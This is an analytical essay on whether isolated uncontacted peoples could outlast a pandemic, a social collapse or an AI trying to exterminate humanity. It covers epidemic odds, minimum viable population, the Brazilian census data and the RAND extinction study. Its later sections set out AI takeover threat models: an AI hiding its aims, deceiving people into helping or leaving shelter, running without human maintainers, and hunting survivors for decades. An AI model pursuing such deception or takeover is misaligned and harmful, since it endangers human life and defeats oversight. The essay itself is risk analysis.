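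There are no figures for isolated groups, and Walker and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody can know how the pandemic affected them. Satellite images rule out a disaster in at least two places. The Acre group's gardens kept expanding over a period that included the pandemic, and in 2020 the isolated Yanomami built a larger settlement than their old one. But the virus could have passed through both groups without satellites detecting it. If everyone in a village of 65 caught it and 2.6 percent died, the death rate among Brazil's recorded Indigenous cases, the village would lose one or two people.

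### The odds of reaching all 196

If each of n groups has the same chance p of infection, and infections are independent between groups, the chance that the disease reaches all of them is pⁿ. Nobody has measured p. Even among Ecuador's contacted communities, only 86 percent had outbreaks, so 95 percent is a pessimistic assumption for isolated groups and 99 percent is a very pessimistic one. The table shows how much the result depends on the number of independent groups or clusters of groups. The figure of 69 excludes the South American groups that governments do not recognise.

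| Separate fates | Chance of reaching all, if p is 95 percent | Chance of reaching all, if p is 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 196 | 1 in 23,000 | 14 percent |
| 69 | 3 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 | 60 percent | 90 percent |
| 1 | 95 percent | 99 percent |

The row for ten applies if the 196 groups form ten clusters of about 20, and a disease that reaches one group in a cluster reaches them all. If the disease has a 95 percent chance of reaching each cluster, it misses about ten groups on average, the same as when all 196 are independent. But it has about a 60 percent chance of reaching every group, and otherwise it misses at least one whole cluster of about 20.

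Treating the 196 groups as ten clusters may be more accurate than treating them as independent. In the Yavari-Tapiche corridor, for example, the same traffickers or fishermen could carry an infection to several groups. Some isolated peoples also meet each other. But the record from the Amazon suggests that diseases often fail to pass between neighbouring societies, so treating a cluster of 20 groups as one probably overstates their shared risk.

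Treating each group's risk of infection as independent would be doubtful even if no two groups ever met, because they would all face the same disease. Suppose it is equally likely that the disease spreads very easily, giving each group a 99.9 percent chance of infection, or less easily, giving each a 90.1 percent chance. The average is still 95 percent, but the chance that the disease reaches all 196 groups is about 41 percent, almost all of it from the first case. The figure of 1 in 23,000 therefore depends on knowing how easily the disease spreads, which nobody would know in advance.

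Differences between the groups make it more likely that at least one escapes, because a disease has to reach even the most protected group to reach everyone. If North Sentinel had a 50 percent chance of escaping, independent of what happened to the other groups, it would halve the chance of the disease reaching everyone. A few hard-to-reach places in different parts of the world therefore add more security than another 50 groups along the same rivers.

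The record of natural epidemics may be a poor guide to an engineered disease. Beckstead argued that infecting isolated peoples would take a special effort, and an attacker who wanted to destroy a country or a government would have no reason to make it. A person or an AI that wanted to kill every human being would have a reason to seek out these groups. A single plan would then link the groups' fates, and the calculations above would no longer apply.

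### If society broke down

A pandemic severe enough to cause a collapse would probably reduce the number of intruders in the forest in the long run, as logging and mining stopped. But during the first months, the infection would be spreading widely while boats and aircraft still had fuel, and the authorities might already have stopped guarding the forest. Walker and colleagues report that conflicts over resources on Indigenous land in the Amazon increased during COVID-19.

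Some people would flee into the forest. Da Silva and colleagues describe Indigenous families in Brazil who moved upstream in 2020 to escape the virus. Moving was sensible for them, but many isolated groups live in the headwaters, and a family that leaves before it knows one of its members is infected could carry the disease to them. Some villages would instead close themselves off, as one did in 2020, which would also protect any isolated group beyond them.

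A collapse would therefore probably increase the danger for groups near roads, towns and navigable rivers, but after the first few months it might reduce the danger for the most remote ones. A disease that, like measles, gives lasting immunity and has no animal host would probably die out among scattered survivors, perhaps within a few years, and a group in the deep forest would only have to avoid outsiders until then.

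### When one group is not enough

A group could survive infection, since the typical epidemic in the Amazonian records left most people alive. Even if a pandemic reached all 196 groups, some people would probably survive in many of them unless it was far deadlier than almost anything on record. But the groups are so small that an epidemic that killed 90 percent of a village of 65 would leave six or seven people, who might all be children or all men.

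Groups that escaped infection could also be too few and too small to last. If each group independently had a 99 percent chance of infection, there would be an 86 percent chance that at least one escaped, but only about a 5 percent chance that five or more did. A group that escaped might have 35 members, or only one, like Tanaru's people in their last decades. Walker and colleagues warn that small groups without links to others are especially vulnerable to chance events, because no neighbouring community can send marriage partners or replace people who die.

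The groups most likely to escape a pandemic may also be the least able to survive in the long term. A few families who hide from everyone are hard to infect, but they have nobody to marry outside their own group. The Acre group is large and lives in several clusters, so it has a much better chance of surviving after a disaster. But it has contacted neighbours, and if one cluster caught the disease, visitors could carry it to the others.

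## Are the groups large enough to continue the human species?

Three isolated populations are probably large enough to last a century on their own: the Pano speakers of Acre, the Mashco Piro and the isolated Hongana Manyawa, each with an estimated 500 people or more. In a simulation based on Brazilian censuses, a population of that size had almost no chance of dying out within 100 years. Most other groups whose size is known have a few dozen members and would need luck, or spouses from other groups, to survive that long. Having land to expand into matters as much as size, because people have often recovered from very low numbers when they had it, while a group that stays small for centuries remains at risk of dying out.

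### How a small population dies out

In biology, a "minimum viable population" is the smallest population with a good chance of surviving for a stated time. A smaller one can die out even if nobody attacks it and food is plentiful.

One danger for a small group is that, by chance, all the children of about the same age are the same sex. A village of 35 people might have eight or nine births in five years, and perhaps six of those children would grow up. The chance that all six are the same sex is 1 in 32, and the chance that this happens at least once in a century, over 20 such five-year periods, is 47 percent. The village could survive this, because people can marry someone older or younger, but many of the possible partners would be close relatives. In a village of 500, about 85 children born in the same five years would grow up, and the chance that they were all the same sex is practically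 zero.

Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, calculated that a family line needs about 2.7 children per woman to avoid dying out, rather than the 2.1 that demographers usually give for replacement. Their model starts with one woman, and the number of children each woman has varies by chance. Even when the average is two, 14 percent of women have none. But 2.7 is probably too high for a village. It is the value of b, the average number of children, that solves this equation:

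(b/2) × (1 − e^(−b/2)) = 1

That condition for survival assumes that a woman's daughters can have children only if she has also had a son. In a real village, her daughters could marry a neighbour's son. In the paper's simulations, six of 100 lines kept growing at an average of 2.1 children. Isolated peoples probably have a wide margin anyway, since women in 81 small-scale societies had an average of 5.8 children, a figure that Hamilton and colleagues used in their model.

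Inbreeding works more slowly. Most people carry some gene variants that do harm only in someone who inherits a copy from each parent. Relatives often carry the same variants, and in a closed population everyone eventually becomes related. Average inbreeding after t generations is roughly:

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^t

Here F is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. It is usually well below the headcount, partly because many people are too young or too old to have children. Suppose a village of 65 has an effective size of 20. After a century, or four generations, F would be about 10 percent, compared with 6 percent for a child of first cousins. If the village stayed that small for 500 years, F would reach 40 percent, compared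 with 25 percent for a child of a brother and sister.

*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) used simulations of 10,000 years to test whether small numbers alone could explain why the Neanderthals, close relatives of modern humans, died out about 40,000 years ago. In simulations of inbreeding alone, which assumed that Neanderthals carried as many harmful genetic variants as people do today, only populations that started with 50 members were at risk, and those that started with 100 or more survived every run. But the simulated populations could grow to 5,000, so the result is reassuring for a group that is small for a few generations and much less so for one that never has room to grow.

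Low numbers can also reduce births, because people struggle to find a partner or enough help with hunting and childcare. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. In the same model, a population of 1,000 always died out within 10,000 years if the effect was strong enough to lengthen the average gap between births from three years to four. Gaps of four years are common among living hunter-gatherers. However, the model's populations grew by less than 1 percent a year to begin with, so they could not lose many births without shrinking. Amazonian populations of about 100 have grown several times faster, which suggests that low numbers did not reduce births much there.

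A fire, flood or raid can destroy a single village, and a group can also lose skills when the people who have them die. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-western Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, and they went without them for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. Walker and colleagues expect small groups at the edge of a people's range to be the most likely to lose skills. They suggest that the Aché, the Awá and several other peoples may have given up gardening in much the same way as the Mashco Piro.

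### Why linked villages last longer

A metapopulation consists of several communities that exchange marriage partners and migrants, so that one can replenish another. Suppose each of five villages has a 20 percent chance of dying out in any generation, whatever happens to the others. If the villages have no contact, there is a 57 percent chance that all five will be gone after ten generations. If people from the surviving villages always resettle an empty one within a generation, the people disappears only if all five villages die out in the same generation, which has about a 0.3 percent chance of happening within ten generations. Real villages would do less well than this, because one drought can strike several of them and visitors can spread disease between them.

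The Neanderthals are evidence that small, scattered groups can last a long time. Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic studies that estimate the Neanderthals' effective population at only 3,000 to 3,900 for more than 350,000 years. Modern humans may have hastened their extinction simply by settling between their groups and cutting those groups off from each other. Roads, ranches and towns now separate isolated peoples in much of the Amazon.

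A very small people can also continue by marrying into another, though a group that hides from everyone cannot. The Juma of Brazil, who barely survived the massacre of 1964, were eventually reduced to Aruká and his three daughters. The daughters married Uru-Eu-Wau-Wau men and had children.

The Acre group is the best candidate for a healthy metapopulation, but Walker and colleagues could not tell whether its communities intermarry. Its two main sites had moved apart since about 2000, and villages in the Amazon often split after violence. If the communities do not intermarry, the group is two or more populations of a few hundred people each.

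### What the Brazilian censuses show

The best evidence on recovery comes from Hamilton and colleagues' study of 238 Brazilian societies, most with censuses covering 40 to 50 years. The median population at contact was 245. Populations then fell by an average of 43 percent, reaching their lowest counts an average of 8.6 years after contact. In a curve fitted to these counts, the decline ends sooner, after about three years, and growth levels off at about 2.8 percent a year.

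About 85 percent of the surviving societies grew, most of them by 3 to 4 percent a year, among the fastest rates recorded for any human population. Some grew partly by taking in immigrants or merging with other societies. Epidemics also tend to kill the very young and the old, so an unusually large share of the survivors can have children.

Population growth did not depend measurably on the year of contact or on the distance to the nearest road or town. If modern medicine had driven the recovery, societies with easier access to it should have grown faster. The finding suggests that survivors of a global catastrophe could also increase quickly without clinics, although Hamilton and colleagues warn that such data may not reveal the effect of health care.

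The lowest population on record for each of 128 societies ranged from 2 to 3,086, with a median of 108. The Arikapú, the Aruá and the Karipuna of Rondônia apparently recovered from fewer than ten people. Twenty societies still had fewer than 108 members at their latest census, and several of these were shrinking.

The study concludes that a minimum viable population in the Brazilian Amazon is about 100 people, but the censuses cannot establish this. The figure of 108 is the median among societies that survived, so half of them survived with fewer. The data also don't show how many societies of that size died out. If ten peoples had each fallen to 50 members and nine had disappeared, only the tenth would be in the censuses.

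The same study's population viability analysis is a better guide. Hamilton and colleagues simulated births and deaths to estimate the chance of extinction, using a program that biologists apply to endangered animals. In the model, women could have children from age 12 to 45, and men from age 15. The researchers raised death rates for the first 20 years to match the losses after contact. They tried starting populations of 2 to 1,024 people, ran each scenario 1,000 times, and counted a population as extinct when only one person was left.

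Within 100 years, 98 percent of the populations that started with two people died out, compared with almost none of those that started with more than 500. Raising births by 10 percent reduced the risk of extinction by 7 percent, and raising deaths by 10 percent increased it by 5 percent. These changes had the most effect on groups of about 15 people, while survival in the very smallest groups depended almost entirely on chance.

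The simulation left out inbreeding and looked only one century ahead, so it understates the long-term risk to small groups. But the extra deaths that follow contact would not occur in a group that a catastrophe left alone. The near-zero risk above 500 people is therefore a reasonable estimate for one century without a further disaster. In 2016 Walker and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the simulation, cited it to support a lower threshold, writing that contacted peoples have reasonable long-term prospects if their numbers do not fall below about 30 to 50.

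### Why the thresholds differ

Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, assumed that humanity would survive if at least 100 people remained close together, and would die out within a few generations if fewer did. He took 100 as a reference point because genetic studies suggested that groups of about 70 people had settled the Americas and Polynesia. If the survivors were scattered across the Earth and could not come together, he thought humanity might need many thousands of them to survive.

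Later research has mostly raised the American figure. Hey (2005), in *On the Number of New World Founders*, estimated an effective founding population of fewer than 80. *A Three-Stage Colonization Model for the Peopling of the Americas* puts it at 1,000 to 5,400, partly because of different assumptions about later migration from Asia. Fagundes, Tagliani-Ribeiro and colleagues (2018), in *How strong was the bottleneck associated to the peopling of the Americas?*, compared DNA from Native Americans, Siberians and Chinese people. Their best estimates were close to 250, but the data were also compatible with up to about 4,000. These are all effective sizes, so if the effective size was a third of the headcount, 250 would mean about 750 people.

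The Polynesian figure needs a similar correction. It is an estimate of about 70 women who settled New Zealand, and it leaves out men because it comes from mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Later work put the number of women at around 200. *Genetic characterization of populations in the Marquesas Archipelago* cites evidence that New Zealand was the goal of a planned mass migration in the early fourteenth century.

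Estimates of founder numbers also come only from settlements that succeeded. Polynesians once lived on Pitcairn Island, but nobody was there when the *Bounty* mutineers and their Tahitian companions landed in 1790. The newcomers numbered fewer than 30, and within ten years only one of the men was alive. Yet by 1856 the island had about 190 inhabitants.

Rodriguez uses a minimum of 100 to 1,000 people and adds that a smaller population would not necessarily die out. Her example is Ashkenazi Jews, ten million people whose ancestors 600 to 800 years ago included a founding group of about 350. They have higher rates of some inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND gives a higher minimum, "a few thousand people", in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, but does not explain how he arrived at it.

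Conservation biologists often use larger numbers. *Estimates of minimum viable population sizes for vertebrates* (Reed and colleagues, 2003) gives an average of about 7,000 adults across 102 species. This is the population needed for a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations, which for humans would be about a thousand years.

The estimates differ mostly because each author asked a different question. The founder estimates concern people who were few for a short time and then multiplied in a country with plenty of land. Reed and colleagues looked for a size at which a population would almost certainly survive many generations, including bad years and disasters. So 100 people can be enough to start a population if they are lucky, while 7,000 is closer to what a population would need to be safe. People may also need smaller numbers than most animals because they share food, care for the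 sick and can deliberately look for partners far away.

### Which groups are large enough

The table sets the main thresholds beside the groups with published estimates. Most of the 196 groups have no estimate at all.

| Threshold | Source | Isolated groups that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 50 people | Walker and colleagues | About half of the villages measured in Brazil |
| 100 people | Hanson | The three largest, and perhaps the Flecheiros, the uncontacted Awá and the Shompen |
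| 500 people | Simulation by Hamilton and colleagues | Pano speakers of Acre, Mashco Piro, isolated Hongana Manyawa |
| A few thousand people | Scientific American | None |
| About 7,000 adults | Reed and colleagues | None |

The survival of the species would depend on the largest set of people who could meet and have children together. The rough world total of 4,500 to 12,700 isolated people exceeds Vermeer's minimum, but it is misleading because it combines groups that cannot meet, such as those on North Sentinel and in Peru. Even the Mashco Piro live in separate groups that may not all intermarry.

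The Yavari-Tapiche corridor has the best prospects for a larger network of groups. If its 26 or so groups average 65 people each, they total about 1,700 people. With 6,200 square kilometres per group, neighbouring groups would be about 80 kilometres apart, which is several days' walk through forest. The groups speak different languages, and some may be enemies.

Rodriguez thinks scattered survivors would probably find each other within a generation, but she assumes they would be looking. One of her main doubts is whether frightened groups would avoid each other, and isolated peoples already avoid outsiders. That could change if the outsiders they fear disappeared. According to Walker and colleagues, people they interviewed after contact said they had stayed isolated mostly because they feared extermination and slavery, and that they wanted to trade.

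Contacted neighbours could make a larger difference. The isolated Hongana Manyawa have about 3,000 contacted relatives who live on the same island and speak the same language. If some of these relatives also survived, the population would be well over 500, but the future of the species would then depend less on the isolated group.

Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors worldwide falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Isolated people number about 8,000 or fewer in total. But her figures are probably too pessimistic for them, because many of the survivors she has in mind would first have to learn how to feed themselves.

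### Room to grow

A group of 500 that grew by 3 percent a year would have 500 × 1.03^100, or about 9,600, members after a century. At 4 percent it would have about 25,000, and at 0.8 percent, the rate in the Neanderthal model, about 1,100.

Gardens would take too little land to limit the population. At nine people per cleared hectare, 9,600 people would need about 11 square kilometres in use at any time, or about 100 in total if each garden produced for three years and then lay fallow for 25. Hunting takes far more land. At the Mashco Piro's present 33 square kilometres per person, 9,600 people would range over about 317,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Italy. People who garden can live closer together, and the Yavari-Tapiche corridor alone would provide about 17 square kilometres for each of the 9,600.

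An emptied Amazon could therefore support a century of rapid growth if the forest survived. Another century at the same rate would bring the population to about 185,000. By then people would have spread along the rivers into many separate communities, so no single epidemic or flood would be likely to kill them all. But if many settlers survived around the forest, an isolated group might have no more land than it has today.

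North Sentinel has little room for growth. A population of 100 growing by 3 percent a year would reach about 1,900 after a century, and the island's 60 square kilometres could hardly feed that many. The Sentinelese would therefore probably stay few unless they reached other islands. A passing survey ship saw lights on the island in 1771, about ten generations ago, and their numbers have probably never been large since. This is some evidence that a small closed population can last for centuries, although nobody knows whether the Sentinelese once married people from neighbouring islands.

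### Would their descendants build an industrial civilisation?

Hanson expects a very small population to repeat much of human history. A hundred people could not run a factory, and perhaps could not even maintain a farming society. They would hunt and gather at first, take up farming when there were enough of them, and return to industry only when farmers were numerous and lived close together. He estimates that humanity would regain its present numbers and productivity within 20,000 years once it grew as fast as early farming populations, which doubled about every thousand years. At that rate, 100 people would become about 100 million in 20,000 years.

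Isolated gardeners would start further along than Hanson's survivors, because they already know how to grow crops. They could also multiply much faster than early farmers at first, as the Brazilian censuses show. But population growth alone would not produce metalworking, writing or engines. Hanson thinks past depletion of natural resources would matter little. That may be too optimistic about fuel, since the most accessible coal and oil are largely gone, but ruined cities would contain plenty of metal.

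The economic historian Joel Mokyr is more doubtful that industry would return. In Beckstead's summary, Mokyr argues that a particular set of cultural practices around science and industry was essential to the rise of advanced technology, and that if these practices had not developed in Europe, they might never have developed anywhere. Beckstead therefore doubts that isolated peoples would rebuild industry, though he thinks even survivors who knew Western science might fail.

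The historical evidence for this view is weak. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, including South America, where people domesticated manioc. Industrialisation began once and spread before any other region had time to develop it independently, so its history does not show how likely a second case would be. The present choices of isolated peoples are also weak evidence of what their descendants would choose 800 generations later.

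None of this determines whether humanity would go extinct, because people can live indefinitely without industry, and *Homo sapiens* did so for most of its roughly 300,000 years. Hanson thinks it matters little on a cosmic scale whether recovery takes a thousand or a hundred thousand years. Rodriguez treats permanent technological stagnation as a separate question, and her estimates cover only extinction within about a generation of the collapse.

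Slow recovery could still matter, because it would leave a small population exposed to further disasters for longer. A RAND report from May 2025, quoted in The Sociable, warns that the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population survived, since it would be less resilient to the next natural catastrophe. The danger would be greatest in the first century or two, when the survivors might all live in one river basin. It would fall as they spread to other regions, which they could do on foot and by canoe long before they developed industry.

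## Could an AI that set out to kill everyone reach them?

An AI that tried to kill everyone would probably miss some isolated groups in a single attack, unless the attack made the whole planet uninhabitable. If it kept searching for decades after the rest of humanity was gone, it would probably find nearly all of them. Their survival would depend on whether the AI could run its machines without human workers and whether it had a reason to keep looking. An AI that only wanted to protect its own power would have little reason to look, because people without computers or armies could not threaten it.

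The question is about future systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that an AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. Researchers often give personal estimates of the chance of "doom". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at 10 to 20 percent but calls all such figures wild guesses. Some researchers use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include a collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, which isolated groups might survive, so the estimates are little help in judging the risk to those groups.

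### RAND's three scenarios

The most detailed study of the question is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then looked for a counterexample involving nuclear weapons, pathogens or the heating of the planet.

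Vermeer's team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads held by nine countries. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Most isolated groups live far from any likely target, so the cold after a nuclear war would threaten them more than the explosions. North Sentinel is more exposed, because nearby Port Blair is the headquarters of an Indian military command. An AI trying to kill everyone might also choose different targets than a general would. The world's 12,000 warheads are too few to hit eight billion dispersed people, but there are enough to target each of the 196 known or suspected isolated groups. Those groups would be protected mainly because nobody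 knows exactly where all of them are.

The team considered pathogens a plausible threat. They could not determine whether an attack using them was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, far more than the few thousand that Vermeer thinks the species needs. But the team concluded that an attacker could probably kill close to 100 percent of the people it infected. Its main obstacle would then be the communities that had cut themselves off.

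Isolated groups would survive such an attack only by avoiding infection. If the disease reached all of them and killed 99.99 percent of people everywhere, about one of their 4,500 to 12,700 members would survive, and nearly all of the 800,000 people left worldwide would be from the connected world. If the disease did not reach them, they would have an advantage over any town that closed its roads, because they were already separate before the first case. A town has to notice the danger in time, and an AI good at deception could delay the warning.

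The heating scenario came closest to disproving the RAND report's hypothesis. Vermeer's team found that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone even if an AI accelerated it, since people could move towards the poles. Deliberate heating on a much larger scale could leave nowhere habitable and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The report called this a true extinction threat that might disprove its hypothesis, although the team was unsure what an AI would contribute.

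In this scenario the attacker would not need to find the isolated groups, and they would probably die before many other people. The Amazon and the Andamans are already hot and humid, and beyond a certain combination of heat and humidity, sweating no longer cools the body and even a healthy person at rest dies within hours. The last survivors would more likely be in Greenland or Antarctica. The best chance of preventing the attack would come earlier, because the attacker would need large-scale industry and would have to hide its purpose from international monitoring. Isolated peoples have no part in that monitoring, so they would depend entirely on outsiders to notice the threat.

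RAND researchers acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several methods, none of which would have to kill everyone by itself. Such combinations matter less for isolated groups than for cities, since most methods that work well against crowds work badly in a forest. But a group that escaped a disease might still go hungry in the cold after a nuclear war, and its weakened members would find it harder to move away from danger.

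### After society had collapsed

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction, and without any one of them it would fail:

- It would need extinction as an objective.
- It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
- It would need to persuade people to help while it hid what it was doing.
- It would need to keep operating without people to maintain it.

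The last of these would usually determine whether isolated groups survived. An AI could use the other three to destroy cities and states while the world economy was still working, but many isolated people would probably be alive afterwards. The RAND authors wrote that, in the pathogen scenario, the AI would then have to take further action to reach isolated groups and kill the remaining survivors. By then, the people who run power stations, repair cables and replace broken parts would be dead. The authors expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down.

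If an AI killed its maintainers before it had machines to replace them, its computers would stop soon after the power did, and anyone it had not yet reached would be safe from it. To keep running without people, it would first need robots that could generate electricity, mine metal, make computer chips and repair one another. Isolated groups would be in far more danger from an AI with such robots, because its attack could continue after human society collapsed.

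An AI could try to use human workers for longer by offering survivors food or protection in return for keeping its machines running and searching the forest. But those workers would also be survivors, so the AI would still need to manage without them before it could kill everyone.

The AI would also struggle to persuade isolated people directly. They have no phones or radios, so it couldn't send them a false message that the danger had passed, which might bring townspeople out of their shelters. No outsider understands the language of the Sentinelese. In the Amazon, the AI could try to work through contacted neighbours, some of whom speak related languages.

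Heating the planet is an exception to this reasoning. The Sociable's list of the minimum capabilities for that scenario does not include operating without maintainers. Once the attacker had done enough damage to the atmosphere, the planet would stay hot even if every computer stopped. Vermeer's statement that an AI would need all four capabilities is therefore probably too strong. The heating scenario is the clearest case in which an AI could kill isolated groups after it had stopped working.

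### The forecasters' case for dispersal

Several participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had made the same argument from dispersal three years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 forecasters included experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They debated in teams and wrote down their reasons, which Rose Hadshar later summarised with the institute.

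One team cited an estimate of about ten thousand uncontacted people who do not rely on the wider civilisation, along with the two million people of the Sahara. Another doubted that even an AI seeking ever more resources would search every small island and jungle village. A third argued that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the most extreme biological weapon.

The claim about a single tribe is too optimistic, since most groups of known size would need luck to last a century alone. It also does not fit the tournament's question, which counted any fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, because one tribe would be far smaller than that. If every isolated person in the world survived and nobody else did, whether that counted as extinction would depend on their true number, which is estimated at 4,500 to 12,700.

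Other forecasters replied that a very advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has yet thought of. Their reply is hard to assess because they named no technology, but it does show a weakness in the argument from dispersal, which is based on the tools people already know.

The tournament's forecasters estimated the chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and separately the chance of extinction. The last column divides the second figure by the first, which suggests how much protection they expected from dispersal.

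| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

These shares are rough, because they divide one median by another and the figures for pathogens come from a separate survey. An extinction that took more than five years might also not have begun with what the tournament counted as a catastrophe. But the difference is large. Both groups apparently expected most AI catastrophes to leave at least 5,000 people alive, but superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. They seem to have expected dispersal to protect people much less from an AI than from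 bombs or germs. A likely reason is that an AI could keep acting against the survivors.

Later events have weakened the superforecasters' case for expecting little danger from AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it too, but by less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, for example, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

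Todd mostly scored forecasts from 2025 about how fast AI would improve. A forecaster can be wrong about that and still be right that the last few thousand people would be hard to kill. The superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent. They raised the figure only to 1 percent when told to assume that artificial general intelligence, which can replace human labour cheaply across the economy, would exist by 2070. Slow progress was therefore only part of their reason for optimism, and the teams' other reasons included the dispersal of the human population.

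The survey also asked about 2200. Under the same assumption about AI, the extra century raised the superforecasters' median from 1 to 3 percent, but the experts' only from 6 to 7 percent. Neither group's forecasts can be checked against events for a long time. The tournament rewarded long-range forecasts partly for predicting what other participants would say, which does not guarantee accuracy.

### An AI with no deadline

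The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, argued in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND had used the wrong threshold. People who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. An AI could likewise take control by showing its strength and disabling resistance, and then bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

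In the discussion below the article, the Observatory's side added that such an AI would not need to hurry, because it might have billions of years. A reader defended RAND for deliberately considering only ways of causing extinction, and asked for a concrete example of how an AI would do it. The reader was right that the Observatory had changed the question, and the Observatory never explained how an AI in control would find the last survivors. But its point about time is important, because the obstacles RAND describes are much more serious for an attacker with a deadline.

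The Rotterdam example does not apply to isolated peoples, because they have no government that could surrender for them and might not know that anyone had taken control of the world. India has sovereignty over North Sentinel but has chosen not to take the island by force. An AI that controlled the Indian state would have India's ships and aircraft and would not be bound by that choice.

A simple calculation shows why time matters so much. Suppose an AI had a 5 percent chance each year of finding any given group, and killed everyone it found. The number of groups left after t years would be, on average:

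196 × 0.95^t

About 186 groups would remain after one year, 70 after 20 years, 15 after 50 years and one after a century. The 5 percent is invented, but any constant chance would eventually give the same result. The forecasters' argument therefore works well for a single attack, and the Observatory's for a campaign lasting generations.

An AI could quickly locate the groups whose gardens are visible to satellites, but nomads would be much harder to find. The search would slow down as only the best-hidden groups remained, unless the AI improved its methods, which it probably would with the resources of a whole planet.

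If an AI searched slowly, survivors could also have children faster than it killed them. Contacted peoples in Brazil have often grown by about 3 percent a year. At that rate, a search that killed 5 percent of the survivors each year would still halve their number about every 32 years, but if it killed less than about 2.9 percent, their number would grow. They would then spread into new valleys and become harder to find. A population in hiding would probably grow more slowly, however, because repeated flight would force people to abandon their gardens and separate them from possible partners.

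Past massacres in the Amazon show the same difference between a single attack and a sustained campaign. A few of the Juma escaped the massacre of 1964 and have living descendants. Settlers repeatedly attacked the people of the man called Tanaru, and eventually only he was left. These killers were few, they had rifles and boats, and most of them wanted land more than they wanted everyone dead. A better-equipped campaign intended to kill everyone would presumably leave fewer survivors.

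Beckstead was therefore probably right that a very powerful hostile force would have little trouble destroying any survivors, if it lasted. The Observatory assumes that an AI that gained control would keep it, but this is uncertain. Some tournament teams expected armed resistance from the world's militaries, and one expected rival AIs to fight each other. Such a war could kill isolated people too, but it could also end the search for them. In the example above, an AI that lost power after 20 years would leave more than a third of the groups alive.

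### Why hunt people who pose no threat?

Even an AI that could find every isolated group might not try to kill them all. According to the Observatory's own argument, control would lead to extinction only if the AI, or the people directing it, wanted that. Vermeer likewise wrote that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. The main question for isolated groups is therefore which motives for killing people would also apply to them.

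Self-protection is the motive that writers on AI discuss most. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it, and adds that it would want to stop people from building rival AIs. That would be a good reason to attack governments, armies and laboratories, but it gives an AI little reason to attack the Mashco Piro, who are as clever as anyone but have no way to switch off a data centre or build a rival AI. One tournament team made the same point with a demeaning comparison of people in remote places to raccoons, which an AI fighting humanity would have no reason to exterminate.

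An AI that planned very far ahead might worry that the descendants of even a tiny group could eventually become rivals, but it would not need to kill hunters and gardeners now to prevent that. Hanson estimated that a small band of survivors could take up to 20,000 years to regain modern industry. Mines, cities and power stations would appear long before advanced computers, and the AI could detect them.

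The forecasters were less convincing when they said that killing remote people would take too many resources. It would for any organisation that exists today, but an AI with industry covering the planet might be able to kill them easily, and to spare them just as easily. If both options took almost no resources, a slight preference could decide which it chose, and nobody knows what preferences such an AI would have.

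Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers it unlikely that a takeover by misaligned AIs would cause human extinction, although it expects large fractions of humanity to die. The author describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. Because the notes are about AIs that want power, they are evidence that an AI is unlikely to want to kill everyone, but they don't show that one that did would fail.

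The greatest danger to isolated groups would come from an AI that sought human extinction for its own sake. A person who wanted everyone dead could give an AI that goal, and Vermeer thinks developers might even unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities. Such an AI would have a reason to kill even people who posed no threat to it, and to search the smallest island for them. Very few people want humanity to end, and fewer still could direct the most powerful AI in the world, so such an AI is probably much less likely than one that seeks control.

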